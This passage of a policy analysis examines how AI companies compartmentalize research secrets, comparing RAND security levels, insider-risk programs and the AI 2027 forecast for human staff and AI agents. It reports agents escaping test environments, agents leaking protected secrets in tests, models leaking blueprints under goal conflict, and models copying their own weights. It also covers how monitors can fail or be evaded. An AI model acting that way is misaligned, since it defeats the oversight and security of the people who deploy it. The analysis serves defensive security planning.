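The EU Code comes closest to treating a model as an insider, because it puts theft and sabotage by models under the same heading as insider threats. But the AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, and companies that haven't signed the Code can show compliance with the Act in other ways.

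The American laws require a developer to describe its practices and follow them, but they set no minimum standard. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to restrict access "as appropriate" is very hard to break. California can also go to court. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over what it said were at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments, and asked for an order requiring safeguards, EconoTimes reported.

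All three sets of rules are mainly about catastrophes, not commercial secrets. A company whose assistant gives a training recipe to 180 unauthorized employees has harmed itself, but it has probably not created the kind of risk lawmakers had in mind. Such a leak is connected to catastrophic risk only indirectly, because a stolen recipe could help someone build a dangerous model without safeguards, and an agent that can get past a compartment might get past other limits too.

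Delaney and colleagues propose a fuller report, which a company would write whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They use the same division into means, motive and opportunity as METR, and apply it both to AI systems that misbehave on their own and to human insiders.

For AI systems, the report would cover the model's research and software engineering abilities, its observed misbehavior, what the company uses it for, its permissions, and how the company monitors it. For people, the report would cover vetting, records of security violations, the number of employees at each level of access, and defenses against manipulation. The part about people would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since a public description of the defenses could help a disloyal employee.

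This would be a large improvement, but the report would also need to connect its two parts. When an employee can reach a secret indirectly, through an agent, the employee's permissions and the agent's could each look acceptable in their own part of the report. A company could fix this by reporting, for each of its most valuable secrets, how many people may open it and how many can question an agent that may open it. If 20 people may open a secret and 200 can question such an agent, a regulator would know to ask what stops the agent from revealing the secret to the other 180.

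## Expert judgment on compartments and insider-risk programs

The new state and European rules don't specify how an AI company should divide up its research methods, so a company that wants compartments has to rely on expert advice. RAND has published the most detailed advice, in one framework for protecting model weights and another for protecting methods. Other writers have proposed extending insider-risk programs, which were designed for employees, to AI models.

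### From guarding weights to guarding methods

RAND (2024) covers only the security of model weights. It leaves out architecture, a model's design before training, partly because an engineer can leave with it in her head and many more people need to know it. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and setting up a program against insider threats. It also judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

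Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took on the harder problem of methods. They kept the earlier report's five classes of attacker and five matching security levels. Of the 44 attack methods they list, 38 come from the earlier framework and six are new:

- drawing secrets out of someone in conversation
- learning them from former employees
- looking over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside a building
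- hiding recording devices inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place

Five of these six involve what people say, remember or display. These five matter much less for weights, because nobody can recite a trillion numbers. OpenAI found a hidden device, a recorder behind a television, in September 2026. Looking over someone's shoulder takes even less equipment. The framework cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers captured sensitive information by sight in 91 percent of attempts.

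Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle of their framework because a company can't lock its methods in one place. They found strong agreement among their experts on this point, and on the danger from insiders and from spies who work through people.

The details rest on less evidence. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by worksheet. Most were security specialists, and the participant list includes only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety.

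The framework also gives two accounts of how the experts rated each attack. According to one chapter, they answered yes or no and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. According to another, the experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5. If the answers were yes or no, a middle score shows only that the experts disagreed, not that any of them thought the attack moderately feasible. Even if all 20 had answered every question and were a random sample of experts, an even split would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, or nearly one point on the scale. Readers can't check the scores, because the appendix that should contain them describes compartments instead.

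These problems make it hard to know whether a particular measure belongs at level 3 or level 4, but they cast little doubt on the broad advice, which most of the experts supported in discussion. The ratings also predate the rapid growth in research agents' work during 2026.

### One question at five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use Dr. Chen's request for one fact about the training recipe to show how the five levels differ.

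| Level | Attacker it should stop | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and several days | She opens the training team's repository and reads the whole recipe |
| 2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 and several weeks | Her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | A researcher cleared for the recipe sends a sanitized summary through a logged channel |
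| 4 | A state agency with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Staff who can't read the technical content pass on her request, and the summary comes back on removable media |

Dr. Chen learns roughly the same thing at every level from 2 upward, and the higher levels mainly make the boundary harder to get around. At level 2, a colleague could still send her the recipe as a favor. At level 3, the recipe is in a compartment with the codeword ALPINE, her own compartment has the codeword SUMMIT, and software enforces both access lists.

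At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every server in the SUMMIT compartment still can't read files in the ALPINE compartment. If Dr. Chen quotes the summary in a new document, the operating system applies the same export restrictions to that document. At level 5, no network connects the two compartments, so a spy agency has to recruit someone in each.

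The example works because Dr. Chen knows exactly what to ask. A researcher with only a vague suspicion that the data and the recipe interact badly would find it much harder to write the request. The example also contains only one question, while the summaries from many questions could together reveal most of the recipe. The monitoring at level 3 checks for unusual transfer patterns, but the framework sets no limit on the total information that may leave a compartment.

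Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognize that AI tools can breach compartments. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reproduce part of a secret method when suggesting the next lines of a program, even if no one asked about the method.

Three of the framework's rules deal with parts of this problem, but each leaves a gap for agents:

- **Training data.** At level 2, the company reviews any use of highly sensitive methods as training data and keeps the resulting model inside "the same security boundary." The rule doesn't specify whether that means the company or the compartment. If it means the company, one model could learn from both ALPINE and SUMMIT without breaking the rule.
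- **Outside assistants.** At level 4, developers who work with secret methods may not use coding assistants that communicate with an outside vendor. An assistant on the company's own servers is acceptable under this rule, even if it reads every compartment.
- **Staff who cross compartments.** At level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one, or in a closely related group. A transfer requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. The rule covers staff and doesn't mention software that works for two teams.

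The framework has no rule on how compartments apply to AI agents. Some of its technical controls would cover agents anyway, since the behavior monitoring at level 3 includes the service accounts that software runs under. The researchers' categories for analyzing the workshop included attacks by autonomous agents and theft by misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended), but neither became one of the 44 attack methods.

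Other experts consider agents' permissions urgent. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security, and they ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance. The paper discloses that one of its authors cofounded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents.

### An AI agent in Dr. Chen's place

RAND's example has only human researchers, so this version with an agent is an extrapolation from the framework's rules and the experiments on agents. In the starting case, the agent runs on a model trained on data from neither compartment, and its notes are empty.

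At level 1, the agent reads the whole recipe in seconds. If 200 copies do the same, the recipe is in 200 contexts and probably in each copy's logs.

Level 2 transfers worst to AI agents because it relies on managers' judgment and a culture of restraint. An agent that can open the training team's folder may well do so to finish its task, and in tests, agents often leaked information they had been told to protect. A company that applies level 2 to its staff should therefore already apply level 3 controls to its agents, starting with an account that can't open the recipe.

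Level 3 suits agents better than people in some ways. The company can grant access for one task and withdraw it when the task ends, and the agent won't reveal the recipe in casual conversation with colleagues. But the monitoring system normally compares a user's behavior with the same user's past behavior, and a new instance has none. The company would have to compare it with other instances that did similar work.

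The summaries are a bigger problem because cleared researchers would have to answer hundreds of agents' requests. An agent inside ALPINE could write the summaries, but someone would still have to check that they don't contain the recipe.

At level 4, file tracking becomes less reliable. The operating system can detect that a program opened a secret file, but not which parts of a model's answer came from it. One server program often runs a model for many agents at once. Unless each compartment had its own server, the system would have to restrict everything that program writes or risk losing track of the secret.

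Now suppose the company has trained the model on transcripts from both compartments. Separate keys still protect ALPINE's files, but SUMMIT's server has to load the model to run it, and the model may be able to reproduce what it learned from ALPINE. Level 5 doesn't solve this either. Someone who carries the updated weights between the two buildings on a drive may be carrying the recipe, and the second person the rule requires can't read the weights to check.

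Shared memory is easier to control. Under the framework, companies at level 4 should minimize or remove databases that serve more than one sensitive compartment. An agent's notes are such a database, so the existing rule is enough if the company applies it to them. At level 5, the agents would have no network for sharing notes.

An erased instance has some advantages over Dr. Chen. She would need a cooling-off period before moving to ALPINE because she remembers SUMMIT, while a fresh instance can start there immediately. An instance also can't leave the company and talk about its work. An attacker can't flatter it at a conference, although hidden instructions in a document may have a similar effect. Most usefully, an instance could read both compartments' files, return a short recommendation and then be erased, like Hanson's copies. Level 5 bars any person from combining its top compartments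 in this way.

The company would have to erase the logs too, but the framework also recommends, at level 4, writing security logs to media that nobody can overwrite. Any secrets in those logs would be permanent. The company could record which files the agent opened without recording their contents, but investigators would then find it harder to reconstruct a leak.

### Models as insiders

In a memo, Pistillo and colleagues argue that the US government should treat AI models as insiders because models have authorized access and can use it to do harm, which is the usual definition of an insider. They link behavior that researchers have seen in tests to harms that insider-risk programs already cover. If a model secretly reports its employer's conduct to outsiders, that may be a leak, and if it copies out its own weights, that may be theft. A mistake can cause what officials call a "spill." They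 add that models may currently pose a higher risk than people, because agencies have insider-risk programs only for people.

The memo would carry over three kinds of measures. An agency would test each model adversarially in conditions like those of its job. It would then monitor the model continuously and try to block harmful actions, and it would add controls that prevent harm even if the model gets past the tests and monitoring. The agency would also define which behavior disqualifies a model and how to withdraw its access. An AI company could apply the same measures to its research agents.

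Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. This reasonably describes the damage, since a leaked recipe is equally useful to a rival whoever leaked it. It is less convincing as a guide to prevention, because much of a human insider program depends on investigating motives such as debt and on deterring people who could lose their careers, and a model has neither debts nor a career.

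The memo's defenders could reply that its three measures don't depend on motive or deterrence. Testing can also look for something close to a motive, such as a goal that conflicts with the employer's. In the staged company experiment, such a conflict was enough to make models leak blueprints. Deterrence still applies to the people behind an attack. The most important priority in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

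A more serious gap is that the memo doesn't discuss how copies can fail together. Text that makes one agent misbehave may also work on a monitor with the same weights. An insider-risk team therefore needs to know which agents share a model and how the company would manage without that model.

Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer mostly defend the comparison between AI and human insiders in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggest the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person." They would also keep the usual order of protective measures, with checks before an organization grants access, monitoring afterward, and good management throughout.

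Martin and Mercer point out some differences between AI and human insiders. Most AI systems can't yet do much physical damage directly, though robots are changing that. Nobody knows what early warning signs to look for in a model, and researchers understand less about how attackers manipulate models than about how they manipulate people. They also expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones, because AI systems can take in more information and are better at spotting patterns in it.

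That last prediction could be wrong inside a company that monitors its agents' notes and reasoning, as METR's test at Anthropic suggested. Such monitoring would become less useful if models learned to do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning.

Martin and Mercer also admit that many practices in their own field, personnel security, have little solid evidence behind them. A company that copies a personnel security program for its agents may copy measures that never worked well on people.

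Nadella (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, reached a similar position without relying on motives. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, he argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He concludes that the controls on what a model can read and do must be outside the model. He also says that an authorized person must be able to stop the model mid-task, and that every meaningful action must leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that Nadella told a Sydney audience in November that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

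This approach fits compartments well, because an external control can keep an agent out of ALPINE whatever the agent is trying to do. But Nadella explicitly sets aside the problem of alignment, and external controls are weakest when an agent needs the secret for its job. A permission system can allow an agent to read the recipe and write reports, but it can't easily detect when a report reveals too much. Like RAND's permanent logs, tamper-proof records conflict with erasing what an agent has read. Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

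Nadella addresses the risk of copies failing together through his "model diversity" principle, under which an important outcome should never depend on a single model and no model should verify its own work. He warns that using one opaque model to watch another can produce "nested black boxes," so a second model can't replace the external controls.

Using diverse models as monitors poses a particular problem for an AI developer because the best alternative to its own model often belongs to a competitor. Using that model could mean sending the competitor the secrets the monitor is supposed to protect. The developer could run a model with published weights on its own servers, but that model may be too weak to detect what the developer's stronger model is doing.

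### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean (2025) predicted that companies would tighten compartments and "heavily silo" their staff in 2027, because agents would do more of the research and fewer people would need to know how it works. The prediction appears in *Security Forecast*, part of AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025.

Dean rates the protection of weights and methods separately. A company reaches a given level for methods if it has a 95 percent chance of keeping the matching class of attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the most useful 10 kilobytes of the past month's findings. A kilobyte is about 170 words, so a company could fail by losing a single paragraph. Dean estimates that stealing methods takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but the forecast's own figures, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month, give a ratio of two billion.

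The forecast defines "privileged access" as permission to see more than a tenth of a company's most valuable recent secrets. The projected number of employees with this access at the leading US company is about 2,000 through 2026, falling to 200 during 2027 and about 100 by the end of that year. The assumed share of these employees who are spies or under coercion starts at 0.5 percent and peaks at 1 percent in 2026. Dean chose the starting rate to roughly match the rate of spying among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important employees.

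At the peak rate, about 20 of 2,000 employees would be leaking secrets. The chance of at least one leaker would be 87 percent among 200 employees and still 63 percent among 100. Dean predicts that the last spy will lose access when the group shrinks from 200 to 100. If the company chose whom to keep at random, that spy would have an even chance of staying, so the prediction depends on the company choosing well or being lucky.

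As of December 2026, the evidence fits the early stages of Dean's forecast fairly well. Dean expected US companies to start in 2026 to limit the data that can leave their data centers, and Anthropic had announced early limits of this kind in 2025. Dean expected little improvement in the protection of methods before 2027. FAS (2026), a January report from the Federation of American Scientists, relays experts' concern that many AI companies' security is still close to that of academic labs or startups. Dean also named Slack as a likely route for stealing secrets, and in October Cathedral's agents reached Slack conversations at Anthropic.

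It is too early to check the boldest predictions. In the scenario, China steals the leading US company's weights in early 2027, and no such theft is publicly known. Agents do far more research than they did in April 2025, but outsiders can't tell whether the number of people who can see a company's most valuable methods has begun to fall, because no company has published it. Neither of Dean's definitions covers the distillation Anthropic has complained about, because the companies it accused used its public interface.

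The forecast's measure also counts only employees authorized to see the secrets, not those who could get them indirectly. A company could cut the authorized group from 2,000 to 200, as Dean predicts, and gain little if the other 1,800 could still get the secrets from an AI assistant.

### What compartments cost in research speed

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about measures that would slow research or change a company's culture. Experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense mostly agreed that the threat was real and that protection would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the expense. People from intelligence work mostly considered shielded rooms and similar physical defenses essential against foreign governments, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

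The burden rises steeply with the level. It is small at level 2, and employees begin to notice the restrictions at level 3. At level 4, they need approval for some foreign travel and have to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. At level 5, the company may require some of them to live on or next to the site.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage points out a less visible drawback of compartmentalizing information about models and algorithms. It leaves fewer "eyeballs" on each research problem, which may slow progress. Brundage adds that companies are right to care about costs, and that employees who change jobs take secrets with them anyway.

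Whether compartments are worth having depends heavily on each person's chance of being compromised. Suppose the 200-person company in the earlier example has secrets worth $1 billion and spends $10 billion a year on research. If each person has a 0.5 percent yearly chance of being compromised, ten compartments cut the expected loss by about $540 million a year, so they are worth having if they waste less than about 5 percent of the research budget. If the chance is 0.05 percent, they save only about $85 million, and the limit falls below 1 percent. Nobody knows the true risk, so two experts could agree on everything else and still reach opposite conclusions about compartments.

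Agents could reduce some of the drawbacks of compartments. A company can assign as many agents to each compartment as its hardware allows, so reviewers would be less scarce. But a thousand copies of one model may all overlook the same mistake, and adding copies inside ALPINE doesn't help anyone see how ALPINE's work affects SUMMIT's. Delays may also matter more for agents than for people. If an agent can finish a task in an hour, waiting two days for a sanitized summary makes the task take about 49 times as long, although the company can give the agent other work in the meantime.

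### Who is left to notice wrongdoing

Compartments also reduce the number of people who could notice and report that a company is doing something wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person who can see a project independently has a 2 percent chance of noticing a serious problem and reporting it. The chance that at least one person does so is 98 percent with 200 people and 33 percent with 20. The same arithmetic applies to leaks, and any rule that reduces the number of people who can leak information also reduces the number who can report wrongdoing it reveals.

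Some problems are visible only to people with access to several compartments. If the training team's data accidentally includes the safety team's test questions, the model's good test results mean very little, but neither team would discover this by checking only its own files. Similarly, workers at Oak Ridge stored uranium dangerously because nobody had told them what it was.

RAND's framework protects whistleblowers starting at level 2, so that staff can report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. The higher levels keep that rule but don't strengthen it, even though they make reporting harder. At level 4, the company marks each person's copy of critical data, plants slightly altered versions of secrets to trace leaks, and analyzes employees' communications, travel and building entries. These tools are meant to catch spies, but a company could also use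 them to identify an employee who sent evidence to a regulator. At level 5, an employee with a concern may not know whom to ask to confirm it, because she doesn't know who works in other compartments.

One level 4 security measure could help by requiring people in powerful roles to take vacations and rotate duties, so that someone else does their work for a while and may notice misuse. Replacing one AI instance with another wouldn't have the same benefit if both had the same weights. A different model would be a better substitute, provided it could do the work.

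A company could also appoint an inspector with access to every compartment. In the example of ten compartments of 20 people, this raises each compartment's yearly chance of exposure only from 9.5 to 10 percent. But the inspector would be the one person whose compromise exposes everything, and a single inspector couldn't read what hundreds of agents produce. An AI reviewer could read it all, and the company could allow it to tell the inspector only which project to examine. The inspector would then depend on the reviewer to notice problems and report them honestly.

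If Dean is right about staffing, only about 100 people will be able to see a leading company's most important research by the end of 2027, and agents will do much of the work. The agents might then be the only ones to see evidence of fraud or a hidden safety failure. Pistillo and colleagues classify a model that covertly reports such evidence to outsiders as a possible insider threat. That classification is understandable, because a model can misread the evidence, or an attacker can plant false evidence to make it send out secrets. The company could instead give agents an approved way to report concerns to the inspector without going through the project's managers.
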